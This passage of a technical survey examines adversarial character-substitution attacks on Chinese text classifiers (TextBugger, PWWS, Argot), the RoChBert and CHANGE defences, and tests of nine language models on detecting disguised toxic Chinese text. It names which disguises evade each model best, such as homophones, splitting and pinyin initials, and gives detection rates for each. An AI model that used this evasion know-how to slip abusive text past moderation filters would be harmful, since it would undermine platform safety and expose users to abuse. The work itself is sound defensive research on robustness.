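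The RoChBert paper compares the method to curriculum learning, in which a model starts with easy examples and moves on to hard ones. The algorithm puts all the versions into one training set without ordering them, so it borrows only the idea of including easier examples. The limit on changes was 45% of the text for reviews and film comments and mostly 30% for the other tasks, so some of the training texts may have been hard for people to read.

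### TextBugger and PWWS in Chinese

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) designed the attack in *TextBugger* for English. When the attack has no access to the model's internal values, it submits each sentence of a text separately to find those that matter most, then deletes the words of each sentence in turn. It can alter an important word in five ways, such as inserting a space, swapping two letters or using a related word. Zhang and colleagues kept only word replacement, but they used strings of characters that look or sound like the original instead of related words, with at most 40 candidates per word.

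PWWS stands for "probability weighted word saliency". It comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, and ranks words by two measurements. The saliency *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is the fall in the classifier's confidence when an "unknown" token takes the place of word *i*. The other measurement, Δ*P*<sub>*i*</sub>, is the fall caused by the best available replacement. The score is

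*H*<sub>*i*</sub> = Δ*P*<sub>*i*</sub> · exp(*S*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*S*<sub>*j*</sub>).

Suppose a text has only two words that can change. Hiding "comfortable" lowers the model's confidence by 0.35, and its best replacement lowers it by 0.10. The figures for "room" are 0.01 and 0.12. PWWS scores the words 0.058 and 0.050 respectively, so it changes "comfortable" first, although replacing "room" would lower confidence more.

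Ren and colleagues allowed only synonyms and similar names as replacements, partly because a spelling checker could undo misspellings. The Chinese version of their attack does use misspellings, with the same kind of look-alikes and sound-alikes as the Chinese TextBugger. The two Chinese attacks therefore change words in the same way, but differ in which words they change and in what order. A third attack picked its words at random.

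### Results with and without a limit

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 test texts, once with no limit on changes and once with at most 20% of the characters changed. The table shows the attacks' success rates on ChnSentiCorp reviews. Each RoChBert figure comes from a model trained on texts made by the same attack.

| Model | PWWS, no limit | PWWS, 20% | TextBugger, no limit | TextBugger, 20% | Random, no limit | Random, 20% |
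|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.62% | 67.66% | 97.45% | 69.26% | 52.77% | 8.19% |
| BERT-base with spelling corrector | 82.75% | 64.86% | 96.49% | 71.25% | 54.42% | 7.56% |
| ChineseBERT | 79.73% | 40.97% | 93.25% | 42.67% | 54.91% | 3.38% |
| BERT-base with RoChBert | 65.18% | 31.63% | 64.45% | 34.92% | 39.49% | 10.98% |

RoChBert roughly halved the success of both serious attacks under the 20% limit. With TextBugger training, clean accuracy rose from 95.33% to 95.83%. These figures imply that accuracy under the limited TextBugger attack rose from about 29% to 62%. But ChineseBERT reached about 55% without training on any altered texts, so an existing model already provided much of this protection.

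The spelling corrector was again Pycorrector, and the attacks could query the corrector and classifier together. Pycorrector lowered clean accuracy on the reviews to 94.42% and gave almost no protection. Adding it made the limited TextBugger attack more successful in 15 of 16 cases across the four BERT-type models and four test sets, usually by a few points. One altered character may lead a corrector to change others as well, which would add errors that the attacker didn't have to make.

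Training with texts from one attack also protected against another. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT-base with TextBugger's texts and then attacked it with PWWS. The table shows PWWS's success rates under the 20% limit.

| Test set | No defence | RoChBert trained on PWWS | RoChBert trained on TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 67.66% | 31.63% | 28.06% |
| DMSC | 61.06% | 46.70% | 27.27% |
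| THUCNews | 25.64% | 5.11% | 6.95% |
| OCNLI | 42.29% | 29.73% | 30.55% |

Training on TextBugger's texts protected against PWWS about as well as training on PWWS's own texts on two test sets, and better on the other two. Zhang and colleagues call this protection against unknown attacks. It is evidence that the classifier did not just memorise one attack's choice of words. But both programs used the same kind of replacement, so the test does not show how RoChBert would handle a kind of alteration it was not trained on.

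### Where the headline figures come from

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that RoChBert lowers attack success by 59.43 percentage points without a limit on changes and by 39.33 points with one, at 93.30% accuracy on unaltered texts. All three figures come from a single combination: film comments from DMSC, the TextBugger attack, and BERT-wwm-ext, a Chinese BERT trained on extra text to predict whole words. The success rate there fell from 99.79% to 40.36% without the limit and from 69.31% to 29.98% with it.

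The main results cover 48 combinations of model, test set and attack. Among them, 59.43 points is the fourth-largest drop without a limit, and 39.33 points is the second-largest with one. The averages over the four models and four test sets are much smaller:

| Attack | Average drop, no limit | Average drop, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 41.2 points | 26.0 points |
| PWWS | 12.5 points | 19.4 points |
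| Random | 13.4 points | −0.3 points |

The random attack seldom succeeded under the limit, so a defence could not lower its success rate much. The large drops in TextBugger's success rate without a limit are harder to interpret. When TextBugger attacked the TextBugger-trained BERT-base on THUCNews articles, it succeeded 9.66% of the time, down from 58.43% without the defence. Yet random replacement fooled the same model on 79.86% of articles, and PWWS fooled it on 81.08%.

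With no limit on changes, an attack that targets important words should not do so much worse than a random one. TextBugger probably stopped early. The original English program skips any sentence that the classifier puts in a different class from the whole text when it sees that sentence alone. If the Chinese version does the same, training may have left it with few sentences to alter. TextBugger's successful attacks on the articles changed only 8% of the characters, whereas the successful random ones changed 65%. The drop without a limit may therefore be due as much to TextBugger's search as to RoChBert.

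PWWS, by contrast, remained effective on THUCNews when there was no limit on how many characters it could change. Its success rate was 81.31% against plain BERT-base, so training on TextBugger's texts made almost no difference. Against BERT-wwm, which had trained on PWWS's texts, the rate rose from 73.77% to 76.60%. But these attacks changed more than 60% of the characters, which would leave an article unreadable to most people. With the 20% limit, PWWS's success rate against BERT-wwm fell from 36.27% to 5.19%. The rates with the limit are a better measure of RoChBert's value, and by that measure it does well on news.

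The sentence-pair task OCNLI is a more serious exception. BERT-base's clean accuracy fell from 71.57% to 67.34% after training with TextBugger's texts, and the other three models lost between two and three points. This may be because the relation between two short sentences can depend on one word. If an alteration hides that word, the model may be learning from a label that is no longer right.

When TextBugger altered the first sentence of each pair, RoChBert cut the attack's success rate within the limit on changes from 35.95% to 24.21% against BERT-base. Accuracy under attack rose five points, from about 46% to 51%, but accuracy on ordinary text fell four points. The defence would therefore improve overall accuracy only if an attacker had altered more than about 45% of all incoming texts. The results were weaker still for the second sentences, which average 11 characters, so the limit allows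 two changes. PWWS's success rate fell only from 52.34% to 47.39% within the limit, and rose slightly without it.

### The simpler version did better under the limit

Zhang and colleagues tested BERT-base on DMSC film comments with parts of the design missing to find out what each part contributes. "Joined" means the classifier receives the graph and BERT vectors side by side, much as in AdvGraph, without the Transformer layer that mixes them.

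| Version | Clean accuracy | TextBugger, no limit | TextBugger, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.02% | 78.75% | 60.19% |
| Graph only, joined | 93.05% | 71.53% | 50.32% |
| Altered texts only | 93.85% | 68.01% | 48.01% |
| Graph, joined, and altered texts | 94.15% | 73.16% | 19.36% |
| Complete RoChBert | 92.75% | 36.36% | 29.22% |

The graph and the altered texts each helped a little alone, and together they helped far more. RoCBert similarly found that a model needs both information about character shape and training that rewards using it.

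Zhang and colleagues rate the complete version best because both attack success rates against it are fairly low. But under the 20% limit, the joined version was ahead by almost ten points and also had higher clean accuracy. Its accuracy under the limited attack works out at about 76%, against 66% for the complete version. The mixing layer helps only when there is no limit, where many altered texts are unreadable and TextBugger may be stopping early. On this evidence, a moderation team would do better to leave the layer out, although the comparison covers only one model, one test set and one attack.

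The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of intermediate texts. On ChnSentiCorp, ordinary adversarial training lowered TextBugger's limited success rate only from 69.26% to 64.09%, far less than RoChBert did, but the model trained that way lacked both the graph and the intermediate texts. A fair test would give RoChBert the same number of altered texts, all from completed attacks. Other researchers would have to rebuild the system to run this test, because Zhang and colleagues have promised code in their public repository but not released it there.

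### Can a simple rule undo splitting?

RoChBert's graph links single characters, so it does not connect 科 to its split form, 禾斗. None of the three attacks splits characters either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover splitting, synonyms or inserted symbols. They argue that BERT is hard to fool with synonyms alone and that the remaining changes "can be filtered by rules easily", but they did not test such rules.

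This argument is strongest for inserted symbols, since a filter can delete punctuation from places where Chinese does not use it. The point about synonyms looks weaker after *Expanding Scope*, where synonyms were the most successful single kind of replacement against BERT on shopping reviews. Splitting is harder to deal with than either, and tests of large language models still included it in 2025 and 2026.

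A rule for rejoining split characters needs a table of characters and their parts. The rule would search a text for neighbouring characters that match an entry and join them, so that 禾斗比 becomes 科比 again. Liu and colleagues used an open table of this kind for Argot, and Taiwan's official character database, CNS11643, has similar data. Its *Word Information*, for example, lists 耳 and 微 as the parts of the rare character 𦗸.

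It also has to choose between overlapping matches. In 木又寸, the split form of 树 ("tree"), the first two characters make 权 ("power") and the last two make 对 ("correct"). Preferring the longest match solves this case. Many components change shape inside a character. The left side of 扛 ("carry on the shoulder") is 扌, a narrow form of 手 ("hand"), and a writer may type either one before 工. The table therefore needs both forms, which makes false matches more likely.

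False matches are the main problem, because many ordinary Chinese words happen to consist of the parts of another character:

| Ordinary word | What the rule would make of it |
|---|---|
| 女子 ("woman") | 好 ("good") |
| 女生 ("schoolgirl") | 姓 ("surname") |
| 火山 ("volcano") | 灿 ("brilliant") |
| 手工 ("handmade") | 扛 ("carry on the shoulder") |

The rule would turn 女子篮球 ("women's basketball") into 好篮球 ("good basketball"), and a review classifier would then mistake the phrase for praise. A developer could exempt words such as 女子 from the rule, but then an attacker could write 好 as 女子, and the rule would not correct it.

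An exact-matching rule also fails when someone combines two alterations. If a writer splits 科 and replaces 禾 with the similar-looking 木, the parts become 木斗. The rule would either find no match or produce 枓, a rare character for part of a roof bracket.

Only the rest of the sentence can show whether 女子 is the ordinary word or a split character. A language model could compare the joined and unjoined versions and keep the more likely one, which should work well for 禾斗比的精神. But this would be a restoration step like TextShield's rather than a simple rule, with the same risk of passing a wrong correction to the classifier. To support the claim that splitting is easy to filter, a test would have to measure how many split characters the rule repairs and how many unaltered sentences it damages.

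## CHANGE: writing candidate original characters into the input

Repairing altered text before classification can destroy evidence if the repair is wrong. CHANGE, short for "Chinese variation graph enhancement", keeps the text unchanged and appends possible original characters, each labelled with its relation to the suspect character. The classifier receives both the altered character and the candidates, and can learn which candidate fits. Xiong and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba and Wuhan University, presented the method in May 2024. Three of them had worked on StoneSkipping.

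### From 筷递 back to 快递

One of their examples is the notice 您有筷递超时未取 ("You have a parcel that is overdue for collection"). The usual word for an express parcel is 快递 (kuàidì), literally "fast delivery", but the notice has 筷 ("chopsticks") in place of 快 ("fast"). Both characters are pronounced kuài, and 筷 is 快 with the bamboo component on top, so a Chinese reader hardly notices the change.

CHANGE first looks for characters that don't fit. A BERT-type model gives every character *w<sub>i</sub>* in the message *C* the probability

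*P*(*w<sub>i</sub>* | *C*) = exp(*f*<sub>*w<sub>i</sub>*</sub>(*C*)) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*f<sub>v</sub>*(*C*)),

where *f<sub>v</sub>*(*C*) is the model's score for character *v* at that position and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. CHANGE flags the *k*% of characters with the lowest probabilities. Xiong and colleagues don't give a value for *k*. At 12.5%, it would flag one of the eight characters in the parcel notice, ideally 筷. The model computes the probability with 筷 still in place instead of hiding it. One run is then enough for the whole message, but 筷 influences its own score.

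The next step is a search in the variation graph for characters that someone might have changed into 筷. Each link in the graph consists of an original, an altered form and one of three relations:

| Relation | Example | Source of the links |
|---|---|---|
| Same sound | 快 becomes 筷 | pypinyin, a program that converts characters to pinyin |
| Similar shape | 未 ("not yet") becomes 末 ("end") | SimilarCharacter, a public dataset based on comparing images |
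| Character to pinyin | 快 becomes kuai | pypinyin |

The third relation adds pinyin strings, which the earlier graphs lacked. CHANGE also uses the links differently. AdvGraph and RoChBert compress a character's links into a single vector, whereas CHANGE writes the linked characters out as text. For the parcel notice, the extended input is

您有筷递超时未取 (sound: 快) (sound: 块),

where 块 ("piece") is another character pronounced kuài. In the real input, a pair of special tokens encloses each candidate and marks the relation.

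The list of candidates can grow long because some syllables have dozens of characters. Each candidate takes three tokens, so 30 candidates would add 90 tokens to an eight-character message, and nearly all the candidates would be wrong.

### A mask around each candidate

CHANGE restricts which tokens can influence each other to keep wrong candidates from distorting the message. In every layer of BERT, each token's vector takes in information from the other tokens in proportions called attention weights. CHANGE sets some of these weights to zero using a table called a mask. The table below shows the mask for the parcel notice. Each row is a token whose vector the model is updating, and each column is a possible source of information.

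| | 筷 | Other message characters | Candidate 快 | Candidate 块 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **筷** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Other message characters** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Candidate 快** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Candidate 块** | yes | no | no | yes |

Only 筷 can use the candidates directly. Xiong and colleagues don't specify whether a candidate can use its own tags, and the table is based on the assumption that it can.

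Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *K-BERT*, had used the same kind of mask to add facts to Chinese text. In their example, "Tim Cook is currently visiting Beijing now", their system inserts "CEO Apple" after "Cook" and "capital China" after "Beijing". The mask stops "China" from affecting "Apple". It does this by adding a number *M<sub>ij</sub>* to the score that determines how much token *i* takes from token *j*:

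*S<sub>ij</sub>* = exp((*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* + *M<sub>ij</sub>*) / √*d*) / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> exp((*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>l</sub>* + *M<sub>il</sub>*) / √*d*).

The vectors *q<sub>i</sub>* and *k<sub>j</sub>* come from the two tokens, and *d* is their length. *M<sub>ij</sub>* is 0 where the mask permits the connection and −∞ where it doesn't. Since exp(−∞) is zero, a forbidden token contributes nothing.

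Information can still travel in two steps. In the first layer, the vector for 筷 is updated with information from 递 ("deliver") and from both candidates. In the second layer, the vector for 递 can draw on this updated vector, which now contains traces of 快. Information about the rest of the message reaches the candidate 快 in the same way. A standard BERT has twelve layers, so there is plenty of opportunity for this exchange, but all of it has to pass through the suspect character 筷.

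K-BERT inserts its facts in the middle of the sentence and has to renumber the words to preserve their order. CHANGE avoids the renumbering by putting the candidates at the end.

### Three exercises with known answers

A developer could add the graph and the mask only during fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data give the right label for each text without identifying the right candidate. If those texts are unaltered, every candidate is wrong, because the flagged characters were already correct. Fine-tuning would then do little to teach the model to use candidates.

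Xiong and colleagues therefore put an extra round of training before fine-tuning. They took about 13 gigabytes of ordinary text from Wikipedia, the online encyclopaedia Baidu Baike and a news collection, and altered it with the variation graph. Because the program had made the changes, it knew the answers to three exercises:

| Exercise | Question for the parcel notice | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack token prediction | Which characters are altered? | Only 筷 |
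| Attack method prediction | What is the hidden label between 筷 and 快? | Sound |
| Attacked character prediction | Which character belongs in the hidden place after "sound"? | 快 |

For a text of *N* characters, the loss for the first exercise is

*L*<sub>ATP</sub> = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [*y<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *y<sub>i</sub>*) log(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)],

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for an altered character and 0 for any other. If the model puts the chance that 筷 is altered at 0.8, that character adds 0.22 to the sum. At 0.1 it adds 2.30. The paper defines *p<sub>i</sub>* as the language model's probability for the character itself, but training would then make altered characters more probable, the opposite of what the flagging step needs. *p<sub>i</sub>* presumably means the probability that the character is altered.

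The other two exercises hide part of the added text and use BERT's usual masked-word loss:

*L*<sub>AMP</sub> = −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *y<sub>j</sub>*<sup>M</sup> log *ŷ<sub>j</sub>*<sup>M</sup> and *L*<sub>ACP</sub> = −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *y<sub>j</sub>*<sup>c</sup> log *ŷ<sub>j</sub>*<sup>c</sup>.

The superscripts stand for method and character, *y* marks the right answer, and *ŷ* is the model's probability for it. If the model gives 快 a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, regardless of how it divides the rest among other characters. The character exercise hides 15% of the candidates if there are more than six and hides one otherwise. The method exercise follows a similar rule.

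The labels are not always clear-cut. "Shape" would be a reasonable answer for 筷 and 快, since one contains the other. In another printed example, 莪 (é, a plant) is labelled as sounding like 我 (wǒ, "I"), although the two only look alike.

The training texts always contain the true candidate and sometimes false ones, so the model can learn to choose between them. Liu and colleagues kept their graph out of pre-training because they feared it would pull the vectors of related names together and blur their meanings. Some of that closeness may help with 筷 and 快, but it could also blur the two characters' meanings in ordinary use and lower accuracy on clean text.

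### Results on three models

Xiong and colleagues applied CHANGE to BERT-wwm, MacBERT and RoCBert. They tested each model on news headlines (TNEWS), pairs of customer questions (AFQMC) and real messages, many of them fraudulent. They altered the TNEWS and AFQMC test texts with the variation graph and, separately, with the Argot attack. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100. "Graph only" means the candidates and mask without the three exercises.

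| Model | Version | TNEWS, graph attack | TNEWS, Argot | AFQMC, graph attack | AFQMC, Argot | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm | Plain | 50.68 | 49.63 | 64.38 | 59.43 | 82.76 |
| BERT-wwm | Graph only | 51.84 | 50.94 | 65.83 | 60.84 | 84.06 |
| BERT-wwm | CHANGE | 53.91 | 52.87 | 67.96 | 62.71 | 85.93 |
| MacBERT | Plain | 52.34 | 51.54 | 66.75 | 61.50 | 84.74 |
| MacBERT | Graph only | 53.49 | 52.62 | 67.67 | 62.40 | 85.69 |
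| MacBERT | CHANGE | 55.37 | 54.22 | 68.99 | 64.20 | 87.01 |
| RoCBert | Plain | 54.88 | 51.83 | 67.11 | 62.07 | 85.94 |
| RoCBert | Graph only | 55.74 | 52.84 | 67.68 | 62.18 | 86.81 |
| RoCBert | CHANGE | 56.94 | 54.22 | 69.05 | 63.03 | 87.61 |

CHANGE improved every score in the table. The paper's text gives average gains of 1.21 points under the graph attack and 1.03 under Argot, but the gains in the table average 2.68 and 2.54 points over the three models and two tasks. The graph alone accounts for 1.02 and 0.97 points of these gains, so most of the benefit came with the extra training. The text also gives a best case of 4.3 points, but the largest gain in the table is 3.58, for BERT-wwm on AFQMC.

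Scores on unaltered text changed little. For BERT-wwm and RoCBert, they rose in three of four cases, by up to 0.87 points, and fell by 0.56 points in the fourth, RoCBert on AFQMC. So the candidate characters did not blur meanings much, despite the fear that they would.

MacBERT with CHANGE beat plain RoCBert on all five measures without RoCBert's resource-intensive pre-training. Under Argot, it also tied with RoCBert with CHANGE on TNEWS and led it by 1.2 points on AFQMC, which contradicts Xiong and colleagues' statement that RoCBert with CHANGE was still ahead of the other two. A team that already uses MacBERT would therefore gain little by switching to RoCBert.

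Only the message test used disguises that people had written. In this test, CHANGE raised BERT-wwm's detection rate from 91.3% to 94.7% and its precision from 75.7% to 78.7%. The test had about 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages, so the model caught roughly seven more harmful messages and raised roughly seven fewer false alarms. All three models improved, which makes pure luck less likely, but they were all tested on the same few messages.

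Even the best version, RoCBert with CHANGE, would raise too many false alarms at this setting, as plain RoCBert would on the chat messages. Judging by its scores, it flagged about a quarter of the harmless messages. The researchers originally labelled 15,000 messages, 2,000 of them harmful, and more than 60% of its flags on that set would be wrong.

### An attack drawn from the defender's own graph

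The graph attack altered characters using the same graph that CHANGE uses to find candidates, so whenever CHANGE flagged an altered character, the original was guaranteed to be among the candidates. The extra training also used alterations from this graph, but spammers have no reason to limit themselves to it.

Research on English had already shown how much such an overlap can matter. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested three defences that rely on a list of synonyms, once with the attacker's list and once with a different one. The table shows accuracy in classifying English news by topic under the synonym attack TextFooler, where undefended BERT scored 19.1%.

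| Defence | With the attacker's list | With a different list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Each defence lost more than half of its advantage over plain BERT. The two lists still overlapped considerably, so a completely unfamiliar list might have reduced the advantage further. Li and colleagues recommended that later studies assume the defender has no access to the attacker's synonyms.

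CHANGE's average gain was almost as large under Argot as under the graph attack. That isn't enough to show that it passes this check, because Argot did more damage and so left more to repair. The next table shows how many points the models lost compared with their own scores on unaltered text.

| Model and task | Graph attack, plain | Graph attack, CHANGE | Argot, plain | Argot, CHANGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
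| BERT-wwm, TNEWS | 3.4 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| BERT-wwm, AFQMC | 4.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| RoCBert, TNEWS | 1.3 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| RoCBert, AFQMC | 3.3 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 6.8 |

On average, CHANGE removed over three quarters of the damage from the graph attack but only a third from Argot. The shared graph probably explains part of this difference. Argot also differs from the graph attack in that it looks for the words that matter most to a classifier.

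Zhang and colleagues' Argot is not a fully independent test either, because CHANGE's graph covers sound and shape, two of Argot's five kinds of change. Xiong and colleagues do not break down their results by type of change. Removing a random half of the graph's links before training, then attacking the model only with the missing half, would show whether the model had learned anything general about resemblance or depended on finding the answer in the graph.

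Argot also did less damage here than in WeChatAI's tests, possibly because Xiong and colleagues prepared the altered texts once and reused them. If so, they never tested CHANGE against an attacker who could query it and search for changes it fails to flag.

### What the three exercises contribute

Xiong and colleagues also trained versions that each left out one of the three exercises. The table shows how many points each version lost on average across the four scores measured under attack.

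| Exercise left out | BERT-wwm | MacBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding altered characters | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Naming the relation | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Restoring the character | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The exercises depend on each other, since the three losses for BERT-wwm add up to 3.7 points, while all the extra training together gained only 2.0. Practice in finding altered characters mattered most for RoCBert, possibly because RoCBert had already learned to treat altered sentences like their originals, so an altered character stands out less. The averages in the paper's text, from 0.47 to 0.61 points per exercise, again differ from its table.

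No version left out the mask or the labels, so it is unclear how much either contributes. No version was given the same extra training on ordinary text without the graph, either. This matters because any BERT may improve a little with more training, and part of the added text was news, like the TNEWS headlines. With CHANGE, RoCBert's score on unaltered headlines rose by 0.87 points, a gain unrelated to disguised characters.

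### When the right candidate is missing

CHANGE can fail at the first step by flagging the wrong character. In 筷递, the odd pairing also makes 递 improbable. If the model flags 递 instead of 筷, the graph supplies characters that sound like dì, such as 弟 ("younger brother"), but not 快. A writer can also alter more characters than CHANGE flags. If CHANGE flags one character in eight and the message contains both 筷 for 快 and 末 for 未, it will miss one of the two. The classifier then has no advantage over plain BERT, and its input also contains irrelevant candidates.

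Flagging the right place doesn't help if the graph lacks the original character. Suppose someone splits 时 ("time") and writes 超日寸未取. CHANGE may well flag 寸 ("inch"), but each link in its graph goes from a single character to another character or to pinyin. Even if 时 appeared among the candidates as a look-alike, nothing would mark 日 and 寸 as two halves of the same character. The graph also has no relation for cross-script forms such as カロ for 加. The moderation test by Wang and colleagues consists entirely of split and cross-script characters, so CHANGE was not built to handle it. The graph even misses some changes of sound, because argot can exchange *in* and *ing*, as in 宁 (níng) for 您 (nín, "you"), and a graph of exact homophones does not link the two.

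In these cases, all the candidates are wrong. The three exercises don't prepare the model for this, because their altered texts always include the true original among the candidates. Fine-tuning on ordinary text may compensate, since all the candidates there are wrong and the model can learn to ignore them.

In the third kind of failure, CHANGE flags a correct character. Because it flags a fixed percentage of characters, it flags something in every message, even an unaltered one. Rare characters in names are likely to be flagged. If the notice is addressed to a Mr 王翀, the model may give 翀 (chōng) the lowest probability in the message and add 冲 ("rush") and 充 ("fill") as candidates. This usually does little harm because the name itself stays in the text, and the nearly unchanged scores on ordinary text support this. But if the quota allows only one character and 翀 fills it, CHANGE will miss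 筷 in the same message. Using a probability threshold instead of a fixed percentage would avoid this conflict, though it would flag more characters in texts full of names.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks may get past the method, and that their tasks may not represent every field in which people use language models. They also expect that the method would need changes to work in other languages. Finally, they raise concerns about the computing power needed to build the graph and then train the model on several tasks.

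### A small fraction of RoCBert's training

The cost is low compared with pre-training a model from the beginning:

| | CHANGE | RoCBert, standard size |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors (Nvidia V100) | 8 | 64 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Texts per step | 64 | about 4,000 |
| Amount of text | 13 gigabytes | 2 terabytes |

CHANGE processed about 6.4 million texts, counting repeats, and RoCBert about 2.4 billion. The comparison slightly favours CHANGE, because CHANGE must start from a finished model, but developers can download one for free. In a separate test with BERT-wwm on TNEWS, 9 gigabytes of text gave satisfactory results, and ten hours of training on 12 gigabytes gave strong protection.

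CHANGE needs more computation than RoCBert to check each message. A language model first processes the message to find suspect characters, and the classifier then processes a longer version of it. RoCBert needs only one run on the original text. Xiong and colleagues measured training time but not the added delay per message, which matters to a platform that checks millions of messages.

In return, the graph is easy to edit. When spammers start using a new pair of characters, a moderator could link them in the graph the same day, while RoCBert would have to be retrained. Nobody has tested how well a trained model uses links added after its training.

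### GPT-3.5 on the same headlines

Xiong and colleagues also gave the TNEWS headlines to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in its version of March 2023.

| Model | Unaltered | Graph attack | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCBert with CHANGE | 56.91 | 56.63 | 54.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.68 | 40.02 | 37.45 |

GPT-3.5 was already 13 points behind on ordinary headlines, so most of the gap does not come from altered characters. RoCBert had learned the dataset's topic boundaries from labelled examples. The losses under attack are better evidence of how altered characters affect each model. Under Argot, GPT-3.5 lost 6.2 points, or 14% of its original score, while RoCBert with CHANGE lost 2.6 points, or 5%. Argot needs confidence scores to choose its changes, and a chat model normally returns only text, so GPT-3.5 probably received headlines that Argot had altered to fool another model. An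 attack aimed at GPT-3.5 might have lowered its score further.

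## Nine language models tested on altered toxic text

Xiong and colleagues tested only one large language model, and only on news headlines. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested nine on detecting abuse, a task platforms would want such models to do. Chat models can do this without fine-tuning because they can follow written instructions. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

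### Only the toxic words change

Yang and colleagues built the CNTP dataset from 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless sentences in a public collection of labelled posts from Chinese forums such as Zhihu and Tieba. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out the toxic words in each toxic sentence, and four native speakers judged 98.6% of its choices correct. A program then altered those words in eight ways, changing 28% of a sentence's characters on average. It left the harmless sentences unchanged.

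The readability check removed fewer than 1% of the altered texts, leaving 20,087 of a possible 20,264. The native speakers had also checked the toxic words in the original sentences, so they may have known what some of the altered versions were supposed to say.

Each model was instructed to answer 1 and quote the toxic part if a sentence contained an attack, an insult, discrimination or a threat. It was to answer 0 for ordinary criticism, such as a complaint about a film, and for sentences with no insult and no clear meaning. A model that couldn't make out an altered word was therefore supposed to answer 0 unless the rest of the sentence was toxic.

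The table gives harmless examples of the eight alterations, along with the nine models' average detection rate when the instruction was in Chinese. The average on unaltered toxic sentences was 86.2%.

| Alteration | Example | Readability (1–5) | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike or missing component | 比 becomes 此 | 3.7 | 69.3% |
| Splitting | 精 becomes 米青 | 3.5 | 69.4% |
| Traditional form | 乐 becomes 樂 | 4.5 | 89.7% |
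| First letters of the pinyin | 生日 ("birthday") becomes sr | 3.5 | 56.5% |
| Full pinyin | 生日 becomes shengri | 4.4 | 79.4% |
| Same or similar sound | 比 becomes 笔 | 4.2 | 51.3% |
| Shuffling | 海上 ("at sea") becomes 上海 ("Shanghai") | 3.8 | 77.5% |
| Emoji | 狗 ("dog") becomes a picture of a dog | 3.9 | 73.6% |

People and models had trouble with different alterations. People found same-sounding characters easier to read than look-alikes or split characters, but the models missed almost half of the toxic sentences that contained same-sounding characters. One possible reason is that a substitution by sound can produce an ordinary sentence with another meaning. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insult that becomes a remark about a building sheltered from the wind. GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger model, accepted the remark as a plain description. A split character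 seldom blends in so well, and its odd appearance may itself make a model more likely to flag the sentence.

### Shape-based changes, model by model

Splitting and look-alikes lowered every model's detection rate. The table shows the results with the Chinese instruction.

| Model | Unaltered | Look-alike | Splitting | Traditional | Same sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.78% | 67.68% | 67.31% | 92.08% | 48.56% |
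| GPT-4o | 81.29% | 66.51% | 74.20% | 93.68% | 48.99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.51% | 61.79% | 59.01% | 94.16% | 44.20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 72.47% | 60.34% | 56.93% | 81.28% | 45.94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.05% | 59.59% | 56.00% | 82.35% | 38.95% |
| GLM-4-Air | 89.48% | 69.58% | 73.19% | 93.09% | 53.19% |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.63% | 85.86% | 83.04% | 94.86% | 68.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.92% | 74.99% | 75.46% | 84.72% | 53.49% |
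| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.58% | 77.10% | 79.05% | 91.13% | 60.65% |

The first three models come from OpenAI and the other six from Chinese companies. Yang and colleagues found no clear advantage for the Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3 lost 27 points on split characters, while GPT-4o lost seven. o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, still lost 24 points on both look-alikes and split characters.

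Traditional forms had the opposite effect on most models. GPT-4o's detection rate rose by more than 12 points, although writing a word in its traditional form does not make a sentence more toxic. Yang and colleagues suggest that the alteration makes models more sensitive to harmful content. A traditional form stands out in a simplified sentence, and in CNTP the word written that way is always toxic. But GPT-4o may also have become more likely to flag any sentence that mixed the two scripts.

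### The same texts under other instructions

The rise disappeared when Yang and colleagues gave the instruction in English. The texts themselves were still in Chinese.

| | Unaltered | Look-alike | Splitting | Traditional | Same sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, Chinese instruction | 86.2% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 89.7% | 51.3% |
| Nine models, English instruction | 80.8% | 55.9% | 54.5% | 80.8% | 37.8% |
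| GPT-4o, Chinese instruction | 81.3% | 66.5% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o, English instruction | 77.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 74.5% | 20.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models detect more when the instruction and the text are in the same language. But switching GPT-4o's instruction to English lowered detection by only four points on unaltered sentences, compared with 34 points on sentences with split characters. GPT-4o may read split characters much less well after an English instruction. The Chinese instruction may also have made it more likely to flag a sentence it could not fully read.

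Tests with shorter and longer instructions also suggest that how readily a model flags text matters. The longer instructions added eight examples, four of them mild complaints that the model should accept.

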